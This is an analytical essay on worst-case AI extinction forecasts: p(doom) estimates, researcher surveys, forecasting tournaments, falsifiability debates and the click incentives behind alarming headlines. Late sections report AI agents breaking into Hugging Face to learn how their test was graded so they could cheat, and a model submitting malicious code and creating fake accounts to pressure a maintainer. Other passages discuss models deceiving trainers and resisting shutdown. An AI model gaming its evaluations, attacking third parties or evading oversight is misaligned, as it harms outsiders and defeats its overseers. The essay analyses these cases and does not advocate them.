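# Why commentators forecast worst-case outcomes from AI, and what this does to policy debate

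## What worst-case AI forecasts are and who makes them

Worst-case AI forecasts are public claims that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, or that there is some stated probability it will. For decades, a few philosophers and computer scientists made such claims to small audiences. Since 2023, the heads of large AI companies, a Nobel laureate and a series of departing employees have made them too, and in September 2026 one such claim drew more than a hundred million views in a few days. Critics argue that people who make these forecasts gain more attention, reputation and money than the evidence justifies. Defenders reply that a grave and uncertain danger calls for early, loud warnings, and that the people who give them often suffer for it.

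### Forecasts, scenarios, warnings and demands

Much of the disagreement over worst-case AI forecasts comes from confusing scenarios, forecasts, warnings and policy demands. A scenario describes what could happen, without claiming that it is likely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) sorts the usual scenarios into those where people use powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make a biological agent, and those where people lose control of the AI. A forecast also gives a likelihood. A warning identifies a danger to guard against, and it can be justified even when the danger is very unlikely. Airlines, for example, print instructions for a water landing without predicting one. A policy demand calls for governments or companies to take a specific action.

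Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off the events of September 2026, put all of these into one thread of posts, and readers noticed different parts of it. Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that he had left out the essential question of what anyone should do. Yet Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes him asking the labs to coordinate and suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

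An alarming forecast can also come with a modest demand. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of severe danger, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he asks that regulation be simple and impose the least burden that will do the job, while allowing that much stronger action may become necessary. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this approach is too slow for his own timetable. Amodei expects "powerful AI" within a year or two, and California's legislators took almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT to pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law. The objection is a good one, but it shows only that his forecast and his demand are hard to reconcile, not which of them he should give up.

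Forecasters often give a single number, known in the field as p(doom), for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar permanent catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collects several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies today's AI, has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20 per cent. Amodei gave 25 per cent, but to things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Because the estimates cover different outcomes, averaging them would be misleading. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly complains that people across the debate use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He thinks that complete extinction is too improbable to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters, such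 as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, are well worth debating.

Researchers and the public also interpret these numbers differently. Axios points out that among researchers, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, whereas the public hears it as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

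A commentator, in the broad sense, is anyone who speaks publicly about where AI is heading. Some are scientists with no employer to answer to, as Hinton has been since he left Google. Others run AI companies, work for them, or recently left one. Advocates such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, work professionally to prevent the catastrophe. Authors, columnists and pundits spread the forecasts to a wider public. One person can belong to several of these groups at once. Paul Christiano used to lead work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and later headed safety at a US government AI centre. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in the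 same week he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control. Pay, status and legal exposure differ a great deal across these positions, so no single account of why commentators make these forecasts is likely to fit them all.

### From Bostrom to the labs

The modern argument took its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Bostrom argued that such a system could pursue goals to which human survival was irrelevant, and that its makers would have to work out how to control it before they built it. The book offered scenarios and arguments but few dates or probabilities.

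In March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful AI systems for six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The case for this demand rested largely on questions about what might happen. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of technology coverage, criticised this in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, writing that the letter offered rhetorical questions and no evidence for an unprecedented existential risk. Yudkowsky thought the letter far too mild, and argued in *TIME* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

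In May 2023, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. The same month, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman were among those who signed it. The statement is strictly a warning rather than a forecast, because it gives no probability, date or mechanism. That is part of the reason so many people could sign it.

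*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, is at the extreme end of these forecasts. Its title predicts, with almost no doubt, that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI.

Meanwhile, people kept leaving the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four departures or mass statements motivated by safety concerns between 2023 and the summer of 2026. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a security test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face,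 a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic soon disclosed similar break-ins at three organisations.

### September 2026

The wave began on 6 September, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay "An Alien Mind". According to Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans*, he wrote that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build better AI systems.

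Two days later Coxon resigned. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. On X he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. His argument was narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, not fake, and said that private companies should not be making this decision alone. In his most quoted sentence, he was describing what other people believe and gave no probability of his own.

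Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supplied the probability that same night. He wrote that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces a follow-up post in which he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improvement. Most coverage did not mention that the two men's dates differ. Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030, while Hubinger's ten years end in 2036.

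On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton whether he agreed with Hubinger that the chance was greater than 10 per cent. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports that he said nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 per cent. Newspapers treated this as an endorsement, but it was a limited one, because Hinton accepted Hubinger's figure as reasonable without calculating his own.

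Coxon's posts passed 150 million views. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders pressed for legislation. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI supported the claim, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop". According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026), Amodei published an essay on 13 September calling for slower AI development, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

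### What proportionate evidence would be

Critics usually say that worst-case AI forecasts lack proportionate evidence, meaning evidence strong enough to justify how confidently someone states a claim. Evidence that is enough for one claim can therefore be far too weak for another.

Hubinger's post puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Saying that AI *could* kill everyone requires a path to that outcome that nobody has ruled out, but his estimate also requires reasons to exclude lower figures. It involves at least three steps: someone builds superintelligence by 2036, people then lose control of it, and everyone dies as a result. If each step were equally likely given the ones before it, each would need a probability of about 46 per cent for the product to reach 10 per cent, which is a lot to establish about a technology that does not exist yet. MyJoyOnline,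 a Ghanaian news site, observed that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone, which is the last step. The "if" in Yudkowsky and Soares's title makes their claim conditional on the first step, but they need near-certainty in the other two.

Sceptics need evidence too, because the same arithmetic applies to them. To keep the overall probability below one in a thousand, a sceptic has to put at least one step at 10 per cent or less, and should be able to say which one and why, rather than just calling the risk a hoax.

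A warning can be justified even when there is too little evidence for a forecast. Suppose the evidence cannot distinguish a 0.1 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. A commentator who puts the risk at "more than 10" per cent or "practically zero" has then overclaimed, but one who says that nobody can rule out 20 per cent, and that this ought to frighten people, has not. Hinton's remarks on *Newsnight* are strongest when read as a warning of this kind. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, 1 per cent seems to remain possible, but that does not justify assuming it and relaxing.

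### Two positions

Some critics say the forecasts distort debate. According to an essay in the British magazine Prospect, reporters have let the industry set the terms. They presume that whoever builds the technology must know best, react with astonishment to executives and alarmed employees, and leave everyone else in what the linguist Emily Bender calls the "sceptics box". On this view, the exact probability hardly matters because the framing is wrong. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules built around "a future fantasy" will leave the industry's present power unchecked. The essay also lists harms that don't require superintelligence, from job losses to the theft of intellectual property. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues that talk of extinction is good publicity and a good sales pitch to investors (NDTV Profit, 2026).

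The other camp sees the forecasts as a necessary warning. People inside the laboratories see models the public has not seen. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) concedes that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise" but calls it reckless to dismiss them because they cannot be verified. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and Coxon said that executives soften in public what they fear in private. If both are right, the public record understates the concern. Some insiders give up money to speak, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares vested. A warning about an irreversible event also has to come before there is proof, because it is useless afterwards.

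### Why someone speaks, and whether the claim is true

Much of this argument consists of one side explaining the other side's motives. Motives are worth knowing, but they don't show whether a forecast is right. If Ng is right that companies gain from talk of extinction, that explains why they talk about it but doesn't change the chance of extinction. Good motives don't make a forecast correct either. Lambert believes, without contradiction, that Coxon acted sincerely and that extinction is vanishingly unlikely.

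A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from the mere fact of a warning. In an example with invented numbers, a listener gives the danger a 5 per cent chance before a researcher raises the alarm. The researcher had a 90 per cent chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 30 per cent chance if it is not, so the listener should move to about 14 per cent. If money or fame would have made the alarm 90 per cent likely either way, the listener should stay at 5 per cent. Such a self-interested warning is still not evidence of safety, and any arguments or experiments that come with it need an answer on their merits.

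The same goes for commentators who play the danger down. Jensen Huang, who called the warnings "made up", runs Nvidia, which sells the laboratories enormous quantities of chips. He benefits if they keep building, but that doesn't prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's approaching stock-market flotation doesn't prove its staff wrong.

The size of a forecast's audience doesn't show whether the forecast is right. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an availability cascade from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it, and this can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one. Coxon's 150 million views do not make him more credible than Sharma, who had one million. The number of experts who agree deserves more weight, but only to the extent that they reached their views independently, and Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had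 all been working at the same company.

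## How much evidence stands behind the forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers since 2016, and its surveys cover a much wider group than Coxon and his former colleagues. It collected answers for its fourth round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, cites this survey against the claim that talk of extinction is a corporate sales pitch, since most respondents are academics with no tie to an AI company.

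### What researchers answer when someone asks

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the team emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The big AI companies now publish less in these venues, so the sample probably underrepresents the people who build the most powerful models.

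On the question that is often quoted, respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18.3 per cent, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Across three wordings of the question combined, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

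The median had doubled from 5 per cent a year earlier, but researchers' opinions probably changed less than that. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10 once a bare majority says 10 or more. In the journal article on the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, depending on the wording. A shift of a few points in that share can move the median from 5 to 10.

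The question also covers outcomes other than death. Someone who expects humans to permanently hand their affairs to machines and live comfortably as their dependants could reasonably answer 50 per cent. The general version of the question also sets no deadline. A survey answer of 10 per cent therefore does not support Hubinger's figure, which covers only the death of every human within the next ten years.

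AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method explains that the 2023 survey asked about the subject in two forms, using four precise questions. Three of the questions produced a median of 5 per cent and the other produced 10. The question with the higher median asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome from AI in general, yet its median was twice as high. Different people saw the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Either figure is enough to show that researchers do not dismiss the danger, but anyone who multiplies the probability by eight billion lives to compare the result with the cost of a law will get twice as large a number from the 10 per cent figure.

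Answers about timing depended far more on wording. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the team asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The team does not know why the answers differ by 56 years.

Critics also object that naming extinction in a question promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts has a good reply to a different worry, that people who found the questions silly gave up halfway. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the final page. But that doesn't account for the nine in ten who never started. If, hypothetically, the researchers who ignored the 2024 invitation were half as likely as the respondents to put the risk at 10 per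 cent or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent instead of 51, which is still a lot of researchers but not a majority.

Researchers who give catastrophe a non-negligible probability don't necessarily worry about it most. In the same survey, 83 per cent called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate poll of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent, answering an open question, named existential risk as their main concern. The two polls are compatible, since a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about everyday problems.

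Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher probability estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round panel of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. Their examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and one severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

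### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a contest in which people had to defend their forecasts, unlike in a poll. It brought together 80 experts, some on AI and some on other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Participants first forecast alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction, they rewarded distant forecasts partly on how well participants predicted other people's answers.

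Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues (2023) reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* that the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent. Individual answers differed far more than the medians. Excluding the seven people who answered zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37 per cent, a factor of nearly 400,000.

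Months of paid argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute then tried again with a smaller group, asking eleven sceptics and eleven worried forecasters to spend eight weeks on AI alone. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12. The two groups barely converged even though they had the same evidence and a financial reason to be right. This suggests their numbers come mostly from assumptions they already held, such as how strange a future they will consider and which side they think has to prove its case.

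Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved, and neither group forecast AI progress well. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. An AI system did so in July 2025. Across that question and three benchmark tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

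The same pattern has turned up since. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts by less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alexander notes in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that an internal OpenAI model has already solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem.

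This record is a reason to trust the superforecasters somewhat less. Their low extinction estimates rested partly on the belief that powerful AI was a long way off, and so far they have been wrong about the pace. But the record isn't a reason to trust the people with high estimates more, because the institute found no reliable link between participants' scores on the short-term questions and their views on extinction.

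### Whether such a number can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore these probabilities. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) goes through the ways a person can justify a probability to someone who doesn't already share it. One is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a young driver's risk from the records of millions of others. There is no record of any species building a superintelligence, so there is no reference class. Another is to reason from a tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the odds of an asteroid strike from the laws of motion and the known population of asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts made this way are feelings expressed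 as numbers, which makes them look like measurements.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters who have earned trust by often being right on ordinary questions haven't shown that they can estimate the chance of very rare events. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of a hundred independent disasters and none of them happens. The forecaster could still be right, because if every risk really were 1 per cent, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disasters. A rival who said 0.1 per cent for each would look only slightly better. Telling the two apart would take many hundreds of cases, and human extinction is a single case. If it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

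The numbers in circulation also differ in their dates and conditions, not only in the outcomes they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts extinction at about 50 per cent, with no date in the statement it cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, on condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The two figures can't be compared directly, because Williams's assumes that governments and companies do nothing, and he could well give a lower figure for the world he expects.

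Defenders of the practice reply that a government that declines to use any number still acts on one, because leaving AI companies alone makes sense only if the danger is small or the remedy useless. They add that the lack of a reference class undermines low estimates as much as high ones. They also argue that if the evidence can't separate 0.1 per cent from 10 per cent, the size of the possible loss has to count for more in the decision, though this argument has its own difficulties. Some people do propose reference classes. Those who worry point to what *Homo sapiens* did to other large animals after a fairly small advance in intelligence, and those who don't point to the many technologies that were wrongly predicted to end the world. Each class implies a clear answer, but nobody has found a neutral way to choose between them, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor objected to.

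Their case is strong against any policy that depends on the exact figure, such as one justified by a cost-benefit calculation with "10 per cent" as an input. It is much weaker against a policy that requires only that the danger is not negligible, such as making companies report break-ins by their own models. The survey is decent evidence that researchers believe the danger is not negligible.

### Stories that no observation could contradict

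*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), an essay by the founders of Mechanize, criticizes the evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Mechanize builds training environments for AI and aims to automate all work. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training gives an AI alien preferences which its makers neither choose nor see, and that these will turn lethal once the system is powerful enough. The essay objects that the book offers almost no empirical research for this and relies instead on parables and an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans invented contraception. It argues that the analogy fails because evolution could change only genes, whereas training adjusts the whole network directly. It also argues that if today's models mostly behave as their makers intend, this should count as some evidence against the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares give such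 behavior very little weight because they think a system may behave well until it no longer has to.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the same charge more bluntly. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says scientific claims need to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

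The criticism of the book is fair, but it doesn't apply to every argument for concern. Some claims about future systems are conditional: if a system has goals of its own and is capable enough, it will have reason to resist being switched off. Critics can dispute the premises of such an argument without waiting for the event. One can answer the complaint about evolution by pointing out that although developers do adjust every weight in the network, they use a simple rule and a simple target, and don't know in advance what the adjustments will produce. People who want evidence can also look for each part of the feared behaviour separately. The worry would be weaker if nobody had ever induced a model to deceive its trainers in a laboratory, though a present-day model doing so doesn't show that a future one will.

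The theory of alien preferences should be judged by whether it predicts something its rivals do not. Engineers had seen AI systems exploit loopholes in their instructions before Yudkowsky's institute existed, though the theory's defenders sometimes credit the institute with foreseeing this. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a goal but, through an oversight, not penalised for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Ordinary engineering experience is therefore enough to predict loopholes. Yudkowsky and Soares specifically predict that the loopholes become fatal and incorrigible past some level of ability, but they don't say where that level is.

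### Which arguments reach people

Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, argued in a 2023 essay titled *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that the arguments people hear about this risk are a skewed sample. A small and very clever community has spent years looking for arguments that AI will destroy humanity, and no comparable community has spent years looking for arguments that it won't. People repeat the most persuasive arguments, so newcomers mostly hear those. Finding them convincing tells a newcomer little about the risk, because clever people could probably have built a convincing case even if the risk were low. Medicine has the same problem when drug companies publish their successful trials but not their failures.

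The point doesn't refute any single argument, and safety engineers are supposed to search hard for ways a system could fail. It has also lost some force since 2023, because several rich companies would now welcome a decisive argument that their product can't kill everyone, and the Mechanize essay shows that people with a commercial stake do write such arguments. But Sempere's effect is still easy to see in who gets asked. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of the leading laboratories, several of whom talk openly about extinction. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were likelier to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. In February 2026, a poll of 59 leaders and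 thinkers in the AI-safety and existential-risk community, whose members belong partly because they found the arguments convincing, produced a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Numbers can spread in the same way as arguments. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Language models learn from published text, which includes the survey's results and many articles about them, so the models' answers add no evidence to the researchers' answers. Some of the people who now say "about 10 per cent" may also have got the number from the survey or articles about it.

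Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a competing explanation, that the sceptics haven't met the arguments. Field surveyed 111 people, about two thirds of them academics, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, thought the risks overstated and believed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The other expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

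The sceptics were also less familiar with AI safety terms. About 63 per cent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that one can always switch the AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement.

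Sempere explains the same figures the other way around: people who find the worry compelling go on to learn its vocabulary, while people who find it silly don't. Field's survey happens to include a test of the two explanations. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings: a sober summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article on AI that avoided the subject. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, the first three should have raised concern. Opinions shifted slightly in that direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

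That counts only modestly against Field's explanation. Just 87 people reached the final part, so about 22 people read each text, and no text took more than five minutes to read. His sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for the study. The survey is stronger evidence that experts hold two coherent pictures of what AI is than that greater knowledge leads to either one.

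### What happened in 2026

Until this year, most of the evidence was opinions, arguments and laboratory demonstrations. Then in July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident outside the laboratory. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping them under control, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The agents were mostly trying to find out how their test was graded so that they could cheat on it.

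The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, had its own incident the same month. In a security test with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that no harm resulted. In the replays it describes, telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

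These cases weaken the view that a model will do roughly what its makers intended. They also answer part of Khlaaf's objection, because the prediction that capable agents would cross boundaries to reach a goal could have proved false and didn't. But the agents at Hugging Face were pursuing a better score, much like the simulated cyclist, and people stopped them and analyzed the episode afterwards. A system seeking power and a system cheating for a higher score would both have broken in. Only continued resistance after people tried to stop the system would distinguish the two, and neither case showed that.

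The other new evidence is METR's November report that development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. This bears directly on the feedback loop that Pachocki wrote about in September. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company to reach that finding, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much. One sceptic of runaway progress replied that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed people in the field, agreed that the debate badly needs more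 and better concrete evidence. The test scores also don't establish that progress has doubled on research problems that nobody has specified yet.

Still, the first step of the catastrophe argument, that someone builds superintelligence within about a decade, is much better supported than it was when the tournament's superforecasters dismissed it. Alexander points out in his letter that Pinker had been doubting since 2019 that the next generation of models would be much more capable than the last, and that each new generation was. There are now small real examples of the second step, loss of control, but no large one.

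The evidence for the third step, in which everyone dies, has hardly changed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News that a superintelligent system could trick a person into making and releasing a deadly virus, and Soares suggested that it might design new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replied that making a pathogen depends on getting sequence, temperature and order right, and that an attempt would more likely fail. If it were easy, he argued, drug design would be easy too. Both sides are reasoning about an ability no system has shown. Xing describes the difficulties of present-day biology, and Larsen answers that a much more intelligent system would overcome them. That may be true, but nobody can currently check it.

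Even a successful attack might not cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the collapse of civilisation from extinction, noting that people live scattered across the planet and that some depend very little on modern infrastructure. A process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill the survivors, though extinction could also happen without a collapse first. The tournament's forecasters seem to have made a similar distinction. The experts' median probability for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity was about four times their median for extinction, and among the superforecasters the ratio was between five and six.

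## How alarming forecasts win audiences and income

The evidence for extinction is much thinner than the evidence for lesser disasters, yet extinction makes the headlines. Critics argue that forecasts of extinction get more clicks than forecasts of serious trouble, that clicks bring followers and followers bring money, and that commentators learn which forecasts earn more. Researchers have studied parts of this explanation, mostly using news about subjects other than AI, and the evidence is much stronger for some parts than for others.

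### What makes people click

The best experiment comes from Upworthy, a website that grew very quickly in the early 2010s by testing its headlines. Editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site showed the most promising ones to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials, run between January 2013 and April 2015. The researchers committed to their hypotheses before they saw the main data. After they dropped trials that didn't compare different headlines, 12,448 remained, with about 205 million headline views. All the headlines in a trial led to the same story, so differences in clicks came from the wording rather than the news.

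In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. On average 1.39 per cent of views led to a click, so one more negative word would add about 320 clicks to the 13,900 expected from a million views. A large news site might care about that, but a single commentator would hardly notice. Other differences in wording can have a much larger effect. In one trial, four headlines for the same story about cannabis had click rates from 0.58 to 0.94 per cent, a gap of 3,600 clicks per million views, though some of that gap is probably chance.

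Robertson and colleagues also expected words associated with fear to raise the click rate, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of fear words in a headline lowered the odds of a click by 0.7 per cent. Sad words raised the odds by the same amount, and angry words had no clear effect. The experiment therefore supports the idea that bad news attracts clicks, but not the idea that frightening words do.

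The Upworthy study is only indirect evidence about AI forecasts. The researchers counted words from a list, which doesn't show whether readers felt afraid, and Upworthy presented itself as a positive news site. Its headlines also drew fewer clicks over the years, which the researchers think may be because readers got used to the style. Warnings about AI have not lost attention in this way so far, since Coxon's resignation drew far more views than the earlier resignations of Leike and Sharma.

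### What makes people share

Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear may matter more for sharing than for clicking. Clicking is private, whereas people share things partly to show others what they care about and which group they belong to. Someone might avoid reading a frightening article but still share a frightening post.

Studies disagree about how negativity affects the sharing of news. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) matched 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites with posts on Facebook and Twitter. Negative articles appeared in 91 per cent more posts than other articles. The difference was 98 per cent on Facebook and 34 per cent on Twitter. The study adjusted for many features of the articles, but it was not an experiment. People may share a report of a plane crash, for example, because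 it is important rather than because it is negative.

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, studied six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts got about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments, with no clear difference in shares. One likely reason the two studies disagree is that Watson and colleagues counted people who posted an article to social media themselves, while Talaga and colleagues counted responses to the news organisations' own posts. People who make the effort to post a link may be the ones the article upset most.

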